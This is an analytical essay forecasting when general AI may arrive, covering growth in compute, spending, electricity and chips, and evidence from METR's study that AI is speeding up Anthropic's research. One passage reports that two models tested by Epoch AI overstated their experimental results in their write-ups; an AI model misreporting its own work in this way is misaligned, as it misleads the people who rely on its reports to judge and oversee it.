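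Letting a model reason for longer improves its answers without new training. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it let the model think for up to 100 times longer. When OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, they wrote more than 100 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person writing 300 tokens a minute without a break would need over 600 years to write that many.

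Agent software gives the model tools and a memory, and shows it the result of each action. In a task with many steps, small gains in the reliability of each step make a big difference to the chance of finishing. For a hotel booking that takes 20 steps, going from 90% to 99% reliability per step raises the chance of completing the booking from 12% to 82%.

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all need the same chips, as do the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. A shortage of chips would therefore slow almost all of these sources of progress at once.

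### How fast are the inputs growing?

Most of the table's rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, and the two companies' spending comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. 80,000 Hours estimated the rate for algorithms from the finding that the computing power needed to reach the same performance falls to about a tenth every two years.

| Input | Growth in a year | Source |
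| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used to train a frontier language model | 5 times | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on computing power | 4 times | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 3 times | Epoch AI |
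| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 80,000 Hours |

These rates multiply. If a company spends 3.5 times as much on training as the year before, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, it can train with 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times as much, which matches the measured fivefold growth. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, the combined effect is equivalent to about 15 times as much computing power. 80,000 Hours uses a slightly lower figure for computing power and gets 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. At that rate, this "effective" computing power would grow 144-fold in two years and about 1,700-fold in three. If training budgets stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates above, it would still grow by 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5 times a year.

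The fivefold rate is less certain for the newest models because companies now reveal little about how they train them. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times. The largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4's, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

The inputs don't determine how fast AI improves, either. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout, so most of the acceleration must have come from using compute differently. Some abilities may not improve with more inputs at all. GPT-5 had far more of every input than GPT-4, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

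### Money

AI companies have to order computing power years before they know whether they can pay for it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An amended filing a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due within twelve months of the end of September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but $213.8 billion of the commitments are cancellable or conditional, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

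Anthropic can probably afford the first year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. Its initial public offering in November then raised $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year.

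These commitments are huge, but they would not keep Anthropic's computing power growing at its recent rate. The company now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, according to Epoch AI. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to about $2.6 trillion a year. Its signed contracts average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To stay on trend, it would have to sign far larger contracts soon.

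OpenAI shows what can go wrong. Its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available, it would last almost three years at this year's rate, but a little over one year if the rate doubled annually.

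Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, though. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. Forlini also reports that early testers disliked GPT-6.2 and that Google was gaining market share. If customers are moving to competitors, OpenAI has a problem but the industry can still pay for larger models.

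Much of the money comes from the big cloud companies, which build the data centres. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that these companies' capital spending was on course for $770 billion this year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calculated the same month that this spending would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so further growth depends more on borrowing and savings. In August, after studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on growth in computing power.

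After about 2027, the money has to come from AI's own revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies has more than tripled every year for over four years, to about $100 billion annualised. If it kept tripling, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, just under a tenth of today's world GDP. Todd thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to AGI. But companies could only earn that much if AI did a large share of the world's office work, so anyone extending the revenue trend is already assuming most of what the trend is meant to prove.

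### Electricity

80,000 Hours estimates that, at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Scaling up another tenfold by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

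The price of electricity is a minor obstacle. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Over five years that comes to $42.5 billion. Even if all running costs tripled, the total would rise by only 21%, so companies can outbid most other users of electricity.

The harder problem is time. A data centre of this size takes about two years to build, and a company that wants to run one in 2029 also needs power plants, grid connections, permits and electricians by then. Companies can get all of these with enough money, but perhaps not fast enough to keep capacity tripling every year.

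### Chips

Chips are probably the tightest limit after 2028. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips. It could increase production quickly by switching its most advanced factories, which used to make mostly phone chips, to AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now take up about half of those factories' capacity, so switching the rest can double AI chip production only once more. After that, production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

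New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced ones all come from the Dutch company ASML. Todd cites an estimate that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would multiply by 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, far below the recent rate of three to five times a year.

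The leading AI companies have partly avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would have over 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean multiplying spending on chips and data centres by about 2.7 every year, even with chips improving by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world output. This could happen only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

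The supply of AI chips already shows signs of strain. The price of renting them had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but in spring 2026 it rose by 30% in four months, as Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A memory shortage could also hold back production, since memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

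Still, companies are getting more out of the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. TSMC could also invest much more than the $150 billion it has invested in the past five years, which is small compared with the revenues AI companies hope for. But even with a larger budget, new factories would take years to build.

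### Data and the cost of reinforcement learning

Pretraining needs ever more text, and a shortage might have stopped progress. Reinforcement learning largely removed this limit for problems with checkable answers. Developers can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. These solutions are better training material than most of the internet, because they include every step of the reasoning and developers have checked the answers.

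There is no answer key for a business strategy or a negotiation. Other models can grade an AI's attempts but are easy to fool, so developers may have to wait for real-world results. For some jobs that could take years, and companies would have to start using AI widely before there were many results to learn from.

Reinforcement learning also used to be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing power for it when training its R1 model, according to 80,000 Hours, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and reaches 50% two years later, while the total grows fivefold each year. Its computing power then grows 25 × 50 = 1,250 times, or about 35 times a year. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Longer tasks add to the problem, because an agent that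 works for hours may get just one score at the end.

This limit was the reason for the early-2026 prediction that METR's time horizon would return to doubling every seven months by 2027. Reinforcement learning has since come to use most training compute, but the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November, though it has another year to do so. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also found in October that all four drivers were still working and that AI had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

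One explanation is that developers went back to larger pretraining runs. Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of trend on some benchmarks. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd suspects it was about five times as large. If so, some of this year's progress came from a jump in size that Anthropic can't repeat every few months. Developers also built better practice tasks for agents, and AI now does some of the research.

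### Why 2030 would be a turning point

If these limits take effect around 2030, the next few years will be unusually important. At 80,000 Hours' rates for current growth, the effective computing power available to AI increases 144-fold in two years. The table shows how long that increase would take at different growth rates. The first two rows use Todd's rates for algorithms, and the slower rates in the other rows are illustrative.

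| Scenario | Computing power, per year | Algorithms, per year | Combined | Time to grow 144-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent growth | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 2 years |
| Chips limit growth | 1.56 times | 3 times | 4.7 times | 3.2 years |
| Algorithms slow too | 1.56 times | 2 times | 3.1 times | 4.4 years |
| Algorithms slow sharply | 1.56 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.8 years |

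Progress on algorithms would probably slow along with progress on chips, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Algorithms also get harder to improve as people make the easier discoveries, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum analysis, finds that the number of employees grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. It projects no hard limit on this growth before 2033.

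Some forecasters conclude that general AI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. They reason that nobody knows how much computing power general AI needs, but that AI is passing possible thresholds much faster now than it will after the slowdown. For example, a forecaster might give each of the next ten tenfold increases in effective computing power an 8% chance of being the one that brings general AI, and leave 20% for "more than that, or never". The chance would then be about 8.6% a year while effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, and would drop to about 3% a year if growth falls to 2.3-fold in 2030.

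That is a large drop, but it doesn't justify "much later". In this example, general AI would have about a 26% chance of arriving in the three fast years from 2027 to 2029, and about a 30% chance of arriving in the ten slow years of the 2030s.

Todd's own odds are also less stark than the slogan. In the 80,000 Hours article, he gives 40% to AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. He adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Suppose his fast scenario runs through the end of 2029. If such AI hasn't arrived by then, the other two scenarios are equally likely, so he should still give it a 50% chance of arriving before 2036.

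The slowdown may also be gentler than the argument suggests, or come sooner. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models. But a financial crisis or a war over Taiwan could cut the supply of computing power well before 2029.

### What if general AI needs a new method?

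The argument also depends on the assumption that general AI will come mainly from growing existing inputs. But reinforcement learning for reasoning, which took off in 2024 when many people thought progress was stalling, more than doubled the growth of Epoch AI's index. 80,000 Hours estimates that a new driver of this kind has appeared every one or two years, and one as fundamental as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, about once a decade. Todd expects at least one new driver by 2030. Researchers are looking for ways to let a model learn from a few examples and keep learning after training, which would address the weakness in long-term memory.

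The possibility of new methods supports the case for an early date, since one could keep progress fast after the old drivers slow down. But it also weakens the claim that the chance of AI matching humans falls sharply after 2030. If fundamental advances come at random, on average once every ten years, there is a 26% chance of at least one in any three-year period, whether it begins in 2027 or 2032. The rate might rise, because there will probably be more researchers and more computing power for their experiments in 2032 than today, even if both are growing slowly. It might fall if the remaining ideas are much harder to find.

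If a model needs a new method to learn a job from experience, then using 1,700 times as much compute to train it won't make it as capable as an experienced accountant, and fast growth in compute until 2030 won't be enough to match humans on every cognitive digital task. In that case, forecasts should depend less on chip production and more on how often researchers discover methods that important, which is much harder to measure.

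## Is AI speeding up its own development, and would that bring general AI sooner?

AI companies now use AI to look for better training methods, including the kind that general AI may need. If this helps them find such methods sooner, forecasts based on past rates of progress give dates that are too late. The best evidence is a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was now the main reason.

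### How the feedback would work

AI research is mostly digital work, so AI can do some of it. According to the feedback argument, this helps a company build better AI sooner, and the better AI then does a larger share of the research. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

The process accelerates only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the remaining discoveries get harder. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third less than seven. If each generation increases the speed by only 20%, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19.

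The need for experiments weakens this feedback, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and thinking faster doesn't give them more chips. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research speeds up with the square root of each, making researchers twice as fast makes research only about 1.41 times as fast. The three generations in the example would then take 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months, so progress would slow slightly. Without help from AI, they would take 12, 18 and 27 months. AI could therefore bring general AI much sooner without causing an explosion of progress.

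AI also has to take over whatever part of the work limits progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which means deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results. According to Anthropic, Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. If progress depends mainly on choosing the right goals and experiments, faster engineering will help less and less.

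### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

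People can mean different things by "twice as fast". In 2025, METR asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, defined in terms of effective computing power. Some participants still seemed to understand it differently, METR reported in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). In the Anthropic study, METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The score of Anthropic's best models had been rising by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29, according to a METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) (roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his forecast").

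This is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how to estimate the difficulty of the test questions, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for the difference that METR considers possible. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

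The estimate also depends on unreleased models, the most recent of which raised it from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in the rate. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

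METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One reason it gives that the acceleration could be smaller than it looks is that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But that period included the arrival of reasoning models, when Epoch AI's index was already rising faster than before.

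METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI working alone still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that it might soon be able to.

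Readers can't check the reasons for the 80% figure. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which may be the most important finding for the feedback argument but is also one of the hardest to check.

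METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It further disclosed that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how the company divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic does not seem to have pushed METR towards a high number, since it had claimed less in public. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, and that METR calculated that one of the indicators in it implied a factor of 1.97. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets if it observes or expects progress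 at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

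The acceleration makes a large difference to a forecast even if the pace never increases again. Someone who expected general AI to take eight more years at the old pace should expect it in 4.2 years at 1.9 times that pace, or 5.7 years at 1.4 times. This calculation applies whether or not AI caused the acceleration, but only if other companies keep up or Anthropic reaches general AI alone, and only if every necessary ability improves faster. AECI consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, so it provides little evidence about abilities that such tests don't measure.

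### How much faster do the researchers work?

If AI caused the acceleration, it must be making researchers much more productive. A simple calculation suggests that this is hard to do. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes coding instant, while everything else takes as long as before. Her output only doubles. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, total output grows by a factor of:

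1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up half of a researcher's working time, making it ten times as fast multiplies output by 1.8, and making it infinitely fast doubles output. To increase output tenfold, AI would have to cut the time the same work takes by 90%, so it would also have to take over much of the thinking, reading and discussion.

Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the first study of time horizons, tested this reasoning against Anthropic's own data in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this could not happen if every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Instant coding would free half of everyone's time, letting them do twice as much of the other work, which would need only twice as much code. So either the extra code replaces some of the other work,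 or much of the extra code has little value. Code could replace other work if, for example, a researcher tries five versions of an experiment instead of spending a day deciding which is best.

Kwa assumes that code can partly replace other work. In his simplest model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, producing M times as much code multiplies the researcher's total output by √M, so eight times as much code gives 2.83 times the output. When he varies how easily code replaces other work, the result stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, the result falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5, and it would be higher if AI also helped with tasks other than coding.

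The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that eight times as many lines of code contain eight times as much useful code. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers' code was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, Anthropic's useful output rose only 4.4-fold. With that figure, Kwa's model for mixed kinds of code gives an estimate of 1.84 to 2.08.

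Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks an even larger correction is plausible. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times. The square root of that is only 1.6. Another reader suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which help the company win customers without advancing its research. A third, who builds software with agents, said his team now tests ideas more easily but finds good ones about as often as before.

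Kwa has a reasonable answer to the complaint about code length. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. The newer models don't write much longer code than older ones, so length explains little of that later growth. But this doesn't address the reader's point that good ideas were still as rare as before.

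A more productive researcher also doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments need chips. Kwa uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed:

Speed of research = (researcher speed)⁰·⁵⁵ × (computing power)⁰·⁴⁵

If researchers work 2.83 times as fast but get no extra computing power, research goes 1.77 times as fast. If they work 1.6 times as fast, which is Rush's figure, research goes only 1.3 times as fast. AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

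Models are even harder to speed up, because they also depend on the computing power used to train them. At 80,000 Hours' rates, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective computing power grows 12-fold. Doubling that pace would mean growing 12 × 12 = 144-fold in a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold. Since 3³·²⁶ is about 36, they would have to progress more than three times as fast.

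Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, uses slightly lower figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers and experiments matter about equally, so she squares this and finds that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she guesses that today's researchers would need to work about ten times as fast.

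Anthropic's staff do report speed-ups of about that size. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji, the figure reached 12 times in October. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli accepted METR's findings at first but later found such numbers hard to believe. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he calculates that even if AI makes researchers only seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its AI. He doubts that the researchers would agree.

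When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of computing power cancels out a gain in researcher speed of (1/0.7)⁰·⁴⁵ᐟ⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.3 times. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

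That estimate is probably too low for Anthropic, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool and the question leaves out everything AI had contributed by December 2025. But asking people what they would give up is a better way to measure AI's value than asking how many times faster they feel, because people can badly misjudge their own speed. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, and the models were much worse, so their slowdown is not a reason to expect one today.

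Tadepalli suggests another possible cause of the acceleration, which is faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but did not publicly rule it out for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its normal rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's model. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a speedup of about 1.5 times from AI and everything else. Some extra growth is likely, because a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. METR may have allowed for this growth in the evidence that Anthropic removed.

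AI and additional experiments most likely both contributed. AI's contribution might grow with each model, while computing power will probably grow more slowly after 2029. If a company triples its computing power for experiments every year, as Kwa assumes, research gets about 1.6 times as fast each year under Greenblatt's formula, even with no change in the researchers. If chip production limits that growth to 1.56 times a year, as it might, research gets only about 1.2 times as fast each year. New chips would therefore contribute most to the feedback in the next three years.

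Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for caution. Tadepalli had stopped counting it among the leading companies because he thought better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. But its newest models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, do very well on benchmarks. If having the best AI for research were already a decisive advantage, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up. But its unreleased models may still be behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

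### Running experiments and choosing them

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method by itself. Its article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* compares the results with a method that people had recently invented. Two models that had not seen this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments but achieved only 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still did not fully solve the task.

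Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger part of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome matches what Anthropic reports about Claude's strengths and weaknesses.

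These failures are consistent with METR's findings, since METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions without people. A company can work much faster if researchers choose the experiments and AI carries them out, even if AI would achieve little alone. OpenAI's agents, for instance, still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, but they save time on the others. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are better evidence about how far AI can speed up its own development before it has to make good choices itself.

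Epoch AI's comparison also sets a high bar for AI, because the human method was one of the ideas that worked out of a great many that researchers had tried. Most human researchers would also fail if asked to invent an equally good method within a fixed budget. A company can also afford many failures. If each attempt by AI had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. At $5,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million, a trivial amount for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing.

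In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar argument from mathematics. He concedes that AI has made most of its progress on problems with checkable answers and has not come up with important new theories. But he thinks AI research needs new theories less than mathematics does. Companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and they can find out by experiment. Patel also reports a researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI is unusually good at combining ideas from different fields and trying them persistently.

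The analogy has an important weakness. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a large test can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. AI could propose 300 methods, but the company could afford to test only a few at full scale. Someone still has to choose which ones, and Kirgis and colleagues, Epoch AI and Anthropic all found AI lacking in this ability.

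AI may improve at choosing, just as it did at coding. Patel cites Anthropic's own data, in which Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and more than 26% in August. This could mean Claude is learning to direct projects, or people are first handing over the projects that need the least direction.

### From a speed-up to a date

On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Lifland and colleagues used it to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They focus on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think AI will probably reach this milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows its development substantially.

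They estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which gives nearly the same number, 1.72. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. A main reason *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gave later dates than *AI 2027* was that the group expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

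Lifland and colleagues arrive at a date for SAR in six ways:

- They extend AI's recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, along a straight line.
- They extend staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. This growth is exponential. A similar method for coding in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extends the speed-up minus one, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 times would precede an equally quick rise to 3 times.
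- They extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated, and to what degree.
- They estimate how much each additional point on the capabilities index speeds up research. This effect has been growing, and they assume that it will keep growing.
- They use a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if better software can sustain the feedback without more chips.
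- They run their own detailed simulation with many different assumptions and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026.

| Method | Date for SAR | Weakest assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress on benchmarks reflects better choices of experiments |
| Reported speed-up of staff | Mid-2028 | Staff can judge their own productivity |
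| Automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The last tasks are not much harder to automate |
| Speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 | A trend from about a year of data will continue |
| Davidson's model | Sometime in 2027 | Software alone can sustain the feedback |
| Filtered simulation | February 2027 | METR's estimate is accurate |

The six dates are close together, but they are not independent, because most of the methods rely on METR's study or on data from Anthropic. If those are misleading, several of the dates are wrong. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who have reconsidered their forecasts since the study, including Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, for the same reason.

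Six months of data on the share of work that Claude leads are not enough to predict when, or whether, that share will reach 100%. If it rose from 1% to 26% in that time and continues along a straight line, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, it will reach 99% around June 2027. But it could also level off at 60% or 80% if the remaining work requires judgement that AI lacks.

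The forecasts are also sensitive to METR's estimate of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues consider a version of the simulation in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. AI's additional contribution would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. But if the overall figure for November was actually 1.3, which would not surprise METR, and AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would have grown only from 0.2 to 0.24. At that rate, it would take almost two years to double.

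The simulation gives the earliest date because it keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, which treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is this large, and thinks METR would be five times as likely to report such a number if it were than if it were not. The forecaster should then put the chance at 17%, since 0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 0.17. If METR would be twenty times as likely to report it, the chance should be 45%.

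This example may be unfair to Lifland and colleagues, because the surprising result could also mean that their old model was wrong and 4% was much too low. They look for such errors but have not reached a firm conclusion. They also find that the simulation gives later dates when it must also match the lower speed-up in May. A forecaster who only partly trusts METR's study should still move towards earlier dates, but a forecast of 2027 depends on accepting both the study's main estimate and one of these ways to extend it.

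### From AI research to every digital task

For general AI, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Since they expect SAR in 2027, they must think that TED-AI could follow within months. For example, if they gave SAR a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then TED-AI would follow by that date in two-thirds of the cases where SAR arrived in time.

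Tadepalli objects that METR's study has no bearing on this step. People who expect general AI much later often accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because researchers also need data from other fields. METR measured only how quickly AI research is speeding up, so its results shouldn't change their minds.

The main reason to think that automating AI research would soon lead to general AI is that an automated researcher could look for general methods. Patel expects automated AI research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. A good candidate for a general method is one that lets models keep learning after training. Fast experiments would help here, because researchers can test whether a model remembers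 last week's instructions without waiting for a career to pass. A solution would improve AI accountants, lawyers and call centre operators at the same time.

AI that could replace the best research team would have to manage projects that last for months, notice its own mistakes and choose sensible goals, all of which are weaknesses of today's models. It would therefore be much closer to general AI, even before it started to work on automating other professions, though it could still be a poor therapist or negotiator.

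For some jobs, AI would have to learn from results that arrive slowly. An automated researcher could build a simulated client for an AI accountant to practise on, but it would need evidence from real clients to check whether the simulation was realistic. Trying the AI with thousands of clients at once would supply more data, but a company would still have to wait a year to find out whether clients still trusted their accountant after that long.

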